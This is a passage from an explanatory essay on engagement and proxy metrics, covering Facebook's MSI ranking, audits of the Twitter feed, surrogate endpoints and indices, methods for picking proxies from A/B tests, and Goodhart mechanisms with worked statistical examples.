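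After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before. Facebook made other changes in the same round, so the improvement may not be due to this cut alone. Users also clicked the angry reaction only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each it would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. Its effect was probably small on most feeds and concentrated on the posts that made people angry.

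Demoting bad posts could not make up for poorly chosen weights. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even when Facebook halved such a post's score to limit its spread, the post could still rank first. Facebook also judged fixes by their effect on the metric itself. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. According to the team's leader, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

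A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company had done significant research and run three tests before launching it. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. Even if all of this is true, Facebook's declared aim was to make people's time on the site more valuable, and many users reported in the surveys of summer 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

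### What Twitter users wanted to see

The leaked documents contain little information about what any particular user would have seen under a different ranking. Milli and colleagues made that comparison for Twitter. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user which emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, whether a political tweet was hostile towards the user's political opponents or allies, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick out convenient results afterwards.

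The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. As a rule of thumb, researchers call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
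| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most for choosing a metric. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, yet users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. The results don't support the claim that engagement ranking shows people only posts they hate, since users preferred its selection across all tweets and it made them a little happier (0.12 SD) as well as angrier.

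Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same roughly twenty tweets, taking the ten each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the user's political opponents, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what users say they want could therefore reinforce their existing views.

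That drawback may be avoidable. The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so they had few civil tweets from opponents to offer. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer tilted towards the user's own side. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising order less than randomly shuffled feeds did, yet they exposed people to opposing views at a similar rate. However, the participants chose from a limited, politically mixed pool, so the result might differ on a platform where users mostly follow their own side.

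The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and it is unclear whether those reactions last. Milli and colleagues note that a 2023 experiment with Facebook's and Instagram's ranking found no significant effect on hostility between parties up to three months later. A seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter) found that moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, while the opposite move had no comparable effect. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), neither move changed how people felt about the other party. The evidence that engagement ranking fails to give users what they want is therefore stronger than the evidence that it polarises them.

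### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

A company that wants its users' attention for its advertisers may give them a feed they spend longer with but value less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can do the same if it infers what they want from what they do. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

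Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as an impulsive self and a considered self, and count only the considered self's benefit as real. Each item in the feed gives the considered self an average value $\bar{v}$, while staying on means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. They call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

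A session then has two parts. The considered self is interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. After that the user would like to leave but gets away only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each costing $W$ and giving nothing. The expected session length $T$ and benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

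If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self stays away from the platform and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.8$. With no moreish content, the user views 5 items on average and gets a benefit of 2.5. The platform could raise the average session to 6 items in either of two ways. Making the content interesting for longer, which raises $q$ to 5/6, increases the benefit to 3. Making it more moreish, which raises $p$ to 0.5, reduces the benefit to 1.5. A platform that tracks average session length would rate the two changes equally.

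If the platform keeps raising $p$, the session grows to 7.5 items at $p \approx 0.71$, where the user's benefit reaches zero. Any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. In the data, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse without warning, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes their account.

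Some moreish content, such as a gripping series, may be worth watching. Suppose that $\bar{v}$ rises with $p$, so that $\bar{v} = 1.5 + p$. As $p$ goes from zero to 0.55, the user's benefit grows from 2.5 to about 4.0, and sessions reach about 6.2 items. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer, up to nearly 12 items, while the benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until $p$ reaches about 0.55, and the platform can't tell from session length when that has happened.

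The model treats items as independent and assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will get out of a visit, which may not hold for people who regret the time they spend online. It also defines what is good for users as what they prefer on reflection, but someone who relaxes with silly videos and later tells a survey that they prefer documentaries may be wrong about the documentaries. Still, the model shows that even a well-intentioned platform needs some information other than engagement to know which kind of content it has.

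### The case for engagement

The most obvious advantage of engagement over the alternatives is quantity. A service gets engagement data from every user on every visit, but it gets survey answers for only a tiny fraction of views, too few to learn one person's tastes directly. Long viewing is also harder to fake on a large scale than a rating, because a person or program has to spend time watching. Small actions are easier to fake, and until 2020 Facebook counted a comment consisting of a single full stop as 15 likes. Engagement also often tracks value, since people tend to abandon films they dislike and finish those they enjoy.

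Netflix provides the best recent evidence for this defence. Its recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members keep their paid subscriptions. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improved version raised viewing hours by 0.37%, the number of plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%.

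Those gains could come from better matches or from titles that just make people want to keep watching. Aridor and colleagues therefore looked at whether people kept watching what they started and whether they liked it. Subscribers in the improved group watched 1.3% more titles past the 15-, 30- and 45-minute marks (or to the end, for shorter titles) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. However, the average play was no better, and the share of plays that got a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think this is because better recommendations led people to watch additional, more marginal titles. If so, people found more titles they liked, as well as some they thought were only all right.

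In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to the records of two million American Netflix users. They estimated that replacing the current recommender with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut engagement by 4%, showing everyone the most popular titles would cut it by 12%, and recommending at random would cut it by 16%. They attribute much more of the effect of recommendations to good targeting than to simply showing people a title.

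All the researchers worked for or with Netflix, and both studies measure benefit largely through engagement. Completed viewing is itself a measure of engagement, and only the thumbs ratings record users' opinions. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to consumers but decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Their results are good evidence that personalisation helps people find things they will watch, but can't show whether Netflix members would, on reflection, prefer to watch less.

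The defence also only partly applies to social media. People choose a film deliberately and spend an hour or two watching it, so they have plenty of chances to reflect on whether it is worth their time. A feed of short posts gives them fewer, and its advertisers pay for users' attention whether or not users are glad to have given it.

### Ranking by surveys and other signals

A service can keep using engagement data but use it to predict users' survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. In a random sample of viewing sessions, Facebook asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It then trains a small model, whose inputs include the main system's engagement predictions, to estimate this rating for every video and every user.

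Surveyed users said that only 48.3% of the videos Facebook's earlier rules had marked as their true interests actually were. The new model raised this figure to 63.2%. The ranking modestly boosts videos with high predicted survey ratings and demotes those with low ones. Meta reports that in a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Ratings should improve when the ranking optimises for them, just as watch time rose when YouTube ranked by it. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that the old ranking had been showing people videos that did poorly on both ratings and engagement.

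Another team at Meta instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like a particular one. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and found that the answers predicted whether users came back the next day better than engagement signals or other survey questions did. Adding the predicted answers to the ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality over a 14-day experiment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the considered self decides whether to visit at all, so a question about returning should reflect its preferences more directly than session length does. But the answers describe what people expect to do, so someone with a habit they dislike could truthfully answer "very likely".

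Users can also describe the feed they want in their own words. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews with the people who would read them. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in these feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in a baseline feed. Feeds built from a structured specification that participants filled in by hand were not rated reliably better than the baseline. People seem to need help stating their preferences, which complicates any ranking that depends on those preferences.

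All these systems rank by what the individual user wants. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested rankings chosen for their effect on society. Their browser extension altered volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 American presidential election, with 9,386 people in the final sample. A control group kept the normal ranking, and each of the others got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible sources with varied politics.

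Across the five alternative rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the gap has widened by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings needn't conflict with a business built on engagement. That seems fair for changes of this size, though the extension worked only on desktop computers, not phones.

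The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on users' well-being, but users reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. Choosing these weights to make politics calmer would therefore give people a feed they enjoyed a little less, while ranking purely by what users want might show them fewer opposing political views. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how to balance these political goals against users' wishes, because surveys and experiments can't determine the right balance.

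## Checking that a proxy tracks the goal

When a team uses a proxy metric, such as hospital admissions or watch time, to choose between changes to its product, it needs to know whether changes that raise the proxy also raise the goal. Before relying on a proxy, teams often check whether people who score high on it also do well on the goal, which is easy to do but isn't enough.

### Why correlation across users is not enough

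Suppose a news app measures clicks but wants its readers to be well informed. Each user's feed has some relevance $r$ and some sensationalism $s$, which vary independently across users with variances of 1 and 0.25. Both attract clicks, so the proxy is $P = r + s$. Sensational stories leave readers a little worse informed, so the goal is $G = r - 0.5s$. The variance of $P$ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the variance of $G$ is 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.0625, and their covariance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. Therefore

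$$\text{corr}(P, G) = \frac{0.875}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.0625}} \approx 0.76.$$

Most teams would be pleased with a correlation that high. Suppose the app then introduces punchier headlines, which raise $s$ by 0.2 for every user and leave $r$ unchanged. Clicks rise by 0.2, but the goal falls by 0.1. An analyst who had fitted a line to the users' data would have found a slope of 0.875/1.25 = 0.7 and predicted that the goal would rise by 0.14.

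Clicks and the goal are highly correlated across users because users differ mainly in how relevant their feeds are, and relevance raises both. The headlines affect only sensationalism, so this correlation can't be used to predict their effect on the goal.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A trial may take years to show whether a treatment prolongs life, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. This is a quicker result that stands in for the one they care about, such as tumour size in place of cancer deaths.

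The best-known failure of a surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. Patients entered the main comparison only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats in a preliminary phase, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) report in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

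Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The surrogate and the outcome are positively associated across patients, and the treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. The punchier headlines are another example.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules the paradox out. Write $W$ for whether someone received the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. Prentice's criterion is

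$$Y \perp W \mid S,$$

which means that among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who didn't. The news app fails this test. If $r$ and $s$ follow bell curves centred on zero, users with the old headlines and a click score of $p$ have an average goal of $0.7p$. A user with the new headlines and the same score would have had only $p - 0.2$ without them, and the headlines also took 0.1 off the goal, so the average is $0.7(p - 0.2) - 0.1 = 0.7p - 0.24$. That gap of 0.24 is exactly the error in the analyst's forecast, which was 0.14 when the truth was −0.1.

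Testing the criterion directly requires data on the treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same people. Researchers who have all three can already measure the treatment's effect on the outcome, so they no longer need the surrogate for that treatment.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures, because a single one rarely captures everything a treatment does. The method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and the short-term results but not the long-term outcome. The other contains short-term results and the long-term outcome for different people, with no record of who had the treatment.

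Researchers first use the second dataset to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results and people's background characteristics. They then calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 in an experiment. In older school records, each extra maths point is associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 1-percentage-point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

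The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once researchers account for background characteristics, which random assignment guarantees. The short-term results must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the link between short-term results and the outcome must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Prentice's criterion is the hardest to meet. If smaller classes also made children more persistent in ways that test scores miss, the index would leave out that benefit. Researchers couldn't detect the omission from the two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the outcome.

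Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and who was treated in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to estimate the programme's long-term effect in Riverside. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate it closely. For employment, the standard errors were 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the early results don't predict.

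They propose building a library of such indices, each checked against many programmes of one type. That seems the right aim, since success in one programme is weak evidence for using six quarters elsewhere. The small standard errors reflect only sampling error, so an index that violates the assumptions can give a precise but wrong estimate.

Such violations are likely for online products. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index can fail even if a change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. For instance, people with a lot of free time may watch more this week and also be more likely to keep their subscriptions. In a model fitted to their records, the estimated effect of viewing will include some of the effect of free time, so the model will overestimate the benefit of a change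 that makes people watch more. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service. Compared with the experiment's results, estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The record at Netflix is better. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 A/B tests, which show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. For each test, they calculated a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the 63-day result from the first 14 days of the same metric. The predicted and actual results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant positive effect, a significant negative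 effect or neither. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant positive effect at 63 days and none had a significant negative effect. Launching on this basis would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant positive effect at 63 days.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. An analyst who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right that often. (The index showed no clear effect in about 86.5% of cases, which would limit agreement to 92.5%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.) The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. Still, Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case that the index is worth using despite its errors. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good changes, because the index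 misses a third of them, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could make room for up to four times as many experiments.

In other settings, early results need more processing to be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by maximising revenue in the first one to six months did not produce detectably better results than existing practice.

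### Comparing proxies across past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check its proxy more directly. It can plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on the goal, which the industry calls the north star, and see whether the two move together. Each point on the plot is a change to the product, which is the right unit for this check.

However, the correlation between users can also appear in the measured effects of tests. Even when a change does nothing, the treatment group will by chance contain slightly more or slightly fewer users with highly relevant feeds, which moves clicks and the goal in the same direction. If the news app ran hundreds of such tests, the measured effects would correlate at 0.76, just as the users do. Sigerson and colleagues suggest creating placebo tests by reshuffling which users count as treated, to show how strong this false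 pattern is.

In real tests this noise adds to the true effects. Suppose the app's past launches changed relevance by amounts with a variance of 0.01 and sensationalism, independently, by amounts with a variance of 0.04. The covariance of their true effects on clicks and the goal is 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.01, and the correlation is −0.32, so clicks are a harmful proxy. Now suppose each test had 50 users per group. The difference between two group averages has 2/50 of the covariance between individual users, so the noise contributes 0.04 × 0.875 = 0.035:

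$$\text{Cov}_{\text{measured}} = \underbrace{-0.01}_{\text{true effects}} + \underbrace{0.035}_{\text{shared noise}} = 0.025.$$

The noise also increases both variances, and the measured correlation is +0.32. The company would conclude that clicks are a fairly good proxy. Real launches have much smaller effects than these, so this can happen even with millions of users.

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) correct for this with a two-level statistical model. They treat each test's true effects as draws from a common distribution, and its measured effects as the true effects plus noise. They can estimate the noise well from the users within each test, so the model can separate it from the variation in true effects. In their artificial example, true effects with a correlation of 0.2 and noise with a correlation of 0.7 would give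 measured effects with a correlation of about 0.53. In their real data, the noise in many of the metrics had a correlation of around 0.6 with the noise in the north star metric.

They then score a proxy by how well its measured effect in a new test would correlate with the true effect on the north star. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects, the score is

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\text{true variance}}},$$

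where both variances refer to the proxy's effects. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Take a closely aligned but noisy metric, with $\rho$ = 0.8 and eight times as much noise as true variation, and a steadier one with $\rho$ = 0.5 and equal amounts. Their scores are 0.27 and 0.35, so the steadier metric wins. With sixteen times as many users, the noise variance falls to a sixteenth, the scores become 0.65 and 0.49, and the aligned metric wins.

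Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 A/B tests from a large recommendation system, using it to weight three metrics that experts had picked. On held-out tests, their combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of weighting the same metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. Both the gains and the score are modest. Under their formula, which assumes that effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the north star's true effect in about 60% of tests. Many of those tests will have had effects too small to matter, but a slight rise in such a proxy is still weak evidence that the north star has improved.

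There is some evidence that removing the shared noise can backfire. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, points out that choosing a proxy only requires ranking the candidates correctly. Suppose candidate A has a true covariance with the north star of 1.0 and candidate B has 0.8, while the noise adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. The measured values are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the random error from having few experiments just as large, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

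This happens only if better proxies also have more shared noise. Provenzano tested that with 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments from a single consumer platform. Provenzano split each experiment's customers into random halves, then measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the north star in the other, so the two estimates shared no noise. The candidates' ranking by this split-half measure had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by shared noise. In simulations based on the same data, ranking without any correction put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% to 73% for the corrections that removed all the shared noise.

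It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere. Only about a tenth of the variation in the platform's measured north-star effects was real, and when Provenzano compared the methods on held-out experiments, no single difference was statistically significant. The news app is the opposite case. Its users who click more are better informed, but most launches increase clicks through sensationalism, so leaving the noise in would favour the wrong proxy. A company can easily find out which case it is in by splitting its customers before it decides on a correction.

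### Sensitivity and agreement

A proxy also has to be sensitive enough to show an effect during a short experiment. The short-term value of the north star usually agrees well with its long-term value, but it may move so little in a two-week test that the team can't distinguish an effect from chance. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system whose north star was the number of daily active users. They measured a metric's sensitivity by how often it showed a statistically significant effect, and its agreement by the correlation between its effects and the long-term effects on the north star. More sensitive metrics tended to have lower agreement, and short-term daily active users had the highest agreement and the lowest sensitivity of all 70.

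Zito and colleagues therefore looked for Pareto optimal weighted combinations of metrics, in which neither sensitivity nor agreement could improve without the other getting worse. One of their search methods divides the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and finds the weights with the highest agreement in each band. The team then chooses one of the resulting proxies using its judgement about the product.

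Researchers tried their chosen proxy on more than 500 related experiments in the six months after selecting it. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star had a significant effect, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never had a significant effect in the opposite direction from the long-term north star in these experiments, and in other analyses this happened less than 1% of the time.

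This is a strong practical result, with two qualifications. "Long-term" means the last week of a 30-day experiment. Zito and colleagues also used measured effects without removing the shared noise, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether the true effects are correlated or only the errors. The later tests partly address this problem, but only for experiments large enough to move the north star metric significantly.

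Zito and colleagues also recommend trying a larger or longer experiment before building a proxy, since that measures the north star itself. Winston Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weighted mix of the proxy and the north star, so a company doesn't have to choose one metric for all its tests. The proxy gets more weight when it is good, and the north star gets more when the experiment is large enough to measure it.

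### Proxies that mislead within groups

A proxy can agree with the goal overall but be wrong for some users, just as a model can predict health-care spending accurately but understate how ill Black patients are. Suppose a change makes everyone watch more videos. It raises retention by 1 percentage point among new users, who are 80% of the total, but lowers it by 2 points among the other 20%, heavy users who get tired of the service. Overall retention rises by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. A company that checks only overall watch time and retention would see both rise and launch the change, even though it makes more heavy users leave.

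*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score for proxy failures within groups of users. It counts a proxy as fragile in a group if the effect on the proxy there has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on all users. In advertising data with about 14 million records, the best proxy was fragile in 13% of cases. In data from a short-video service with about 7,000 users, it was fragile in 68% of cases, although the overall effect on the proxy had the right sign in 97% of experiments.

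These percentages are weak evidence of how often real proxies mislead. The experiments were simulations, and the 50 advertising ones were random slices of a single trial, so they all tested the same treatment. Amudala did not correct for the number of groups compared, and some of the opposite signs may be due to chance. The high rates of correct decisions are also uninformative, because almost every simulated change was beneficial and launching all of them would have been right just as often.

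A deeper flaw is that the definition compares a group's proxy effect with the long-term effect on everyone. In the video example, watch time rises among heavy users and retention rises overall, so the score would not flag the heavy users. If heavy users had watched less and left in greater numbers, the proxy would have been scored as fragile in that group even though watch time and retention fell together. A better test compares the proxy and the goal within the same group. This requires long-term results for each group, with enough users to measure them. The public data that Amudala used can't show how common such failures are on real platforms.

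### Changes nobody has tried

All of these methods use past data to judge a new change, so they work only if the new change resembles the old ones. Tripuraneni et al. and Zito et al. state this as an assumption about how experiments arise, and Athey et al. need their two datasets to be comparable. Testing a proxy on past experiments can't show that it will track the goal for a kind of change that none of them included.

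Suppose, for example, that every launch at the news app so far had changed only relevance. Each would have moved clicks and the goal by the same amount, so the true effects would correlate perfectly. Ten thousand more experiments like those would make the company more confident in clicks without testing the effect of sensationalism. The first launch of punchier headlines would then raise clicks and lower the goal.

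The experts at the workshop agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same class. One gave the example of a company that finds that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. The company then starts sending a notification every 7 days, which brings people back on the day of measurement but gives them no new reason to still be there on day 60. A surrogate can also go out of date within a class, as teams test different notifications over the years.

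Most participants nevertheless thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. But they also say systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams stop most experiments with very bad early results, so they seldom learn how those would have turned out.

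The documented reversals, in which a change's short-term and long-term effects are opposite, often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some of the quality signals, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group.

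The only real way to check a proxy for a new kind of change is to run an experiment long enough to measure the goal. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few such experiments valuable. Zito and colleagues recommend always withholding launches approved using the proxy from one group of users, so that the company can see whether those launches together improved the north star. However, this comparison reveals a bad proxy only after the launches, and a model trained to raise the proxy can find new ways of raising it much faster than engineers can.

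## Deciding how hard to optimise a proxy

A proxy that tracked the goal in past experiments can still fail once a team optimises it, because optimisation selects whatever scores highest, which is often something no experiment included. How hard the team should optimise the proxy therefore depends largely on its errors among the highest scores, where the team has the least data.

### Four mechanisms

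Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. They call the simplest one regressional. A high score reflects partly the goal and partly error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 work on the theory of decision-making agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but not as well as their height suggests, because ability also depends on many other things.

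The extremal mechanism operates when high scores lie in a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for, so damage at its highest readings will be worse than the lower readings would predict. The same can happen when a team fits a simple rule to a narrow range of data. Suppose each daily notification from the news app adds one visit per reader, while $x$ notifications a day give readers a benefit of $x - 0.1x^2$. In experiments with up to one notification a day, visits and benefit would rise almost equally. However, the benefit peaks at five notifications and returns to zero at ten, while visits keep climbing.

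In the causal mechanism, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but padding adds words without adding information. The news app raised clicks in the same way when it made its headlines punchier.

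The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant separate such cases, in which the reward creates the motive, from those in which people already had a motive and exploit a metric they know someone will use, as when a spammer studies a ranking formula.

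The four often occur together, but they call for different remedies, and the regressional mechanism on its own may not need one.

### When errors follow a bell curve

Write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and that both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, centred on zero. To find the expected goal at a given score, choose a number $b$ such that the remainder $G - bM$ is uncorrelated with $M$. Since $\text{Cov}(G, M) = \text{Var}(G)$, this requires

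$$\text{Var}(G) - b\,(\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)) = 0.$$

For variables that are jointly normal, uncorrelated also means independent, so knowing $M$ gives no information about the remainder, which averages zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = bm = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)}.$$

If both variances are 1, the expected goal is half the score. Now suppose a team scores 1,000 candidate designs and picks the highest. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, and $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's expected score is about 4.6. Its expected goal is about 2.3. The team will be disappointed if it took the score at face value, but 2.3 is still far better than the zero it would get by choosing at random. (If it could rank by the goal itself, it would get 3.24.)

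Selecting from more candidates also keeps helping. The winner's expected goal value is 1.1 with 10 candidates and 3.4 with a million. The proxy does become less informative among the top candidates: its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. Further selection should therefore be expected to help less, but this is no reason to undo it.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four types to beat, because a team can use Bayes' rule to correct for it. If the goal and the error are normally distributed, this means multiplying each score by the fraction above. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose design A scores 4 in a small trial with an error variance of 3, and design B scores 3 in a larger trial with an error variance of 0.5. If the goal has a variance of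 1, their expected values are 4 × 1/4 = 1 and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2, so the team should choose B.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of the four categories, objects that the regressional category doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some force, since nothing collapses in this example. The critique also calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful.

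### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but uncommon rather than negligible under a heavy-tailed one. Suppose half of the videos on a service are good ($G = 1$) and half are worthless ($G = 0$). Each video's score is $G$ plus an error of at least 0.1, and the error exceeds any $x > 0.1$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$. The service shows only videos that score above a threshold.

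| Threshold | Videos that pass | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 85,000 | 66% |
| 11 | 1 in 1.1 million | 57% |

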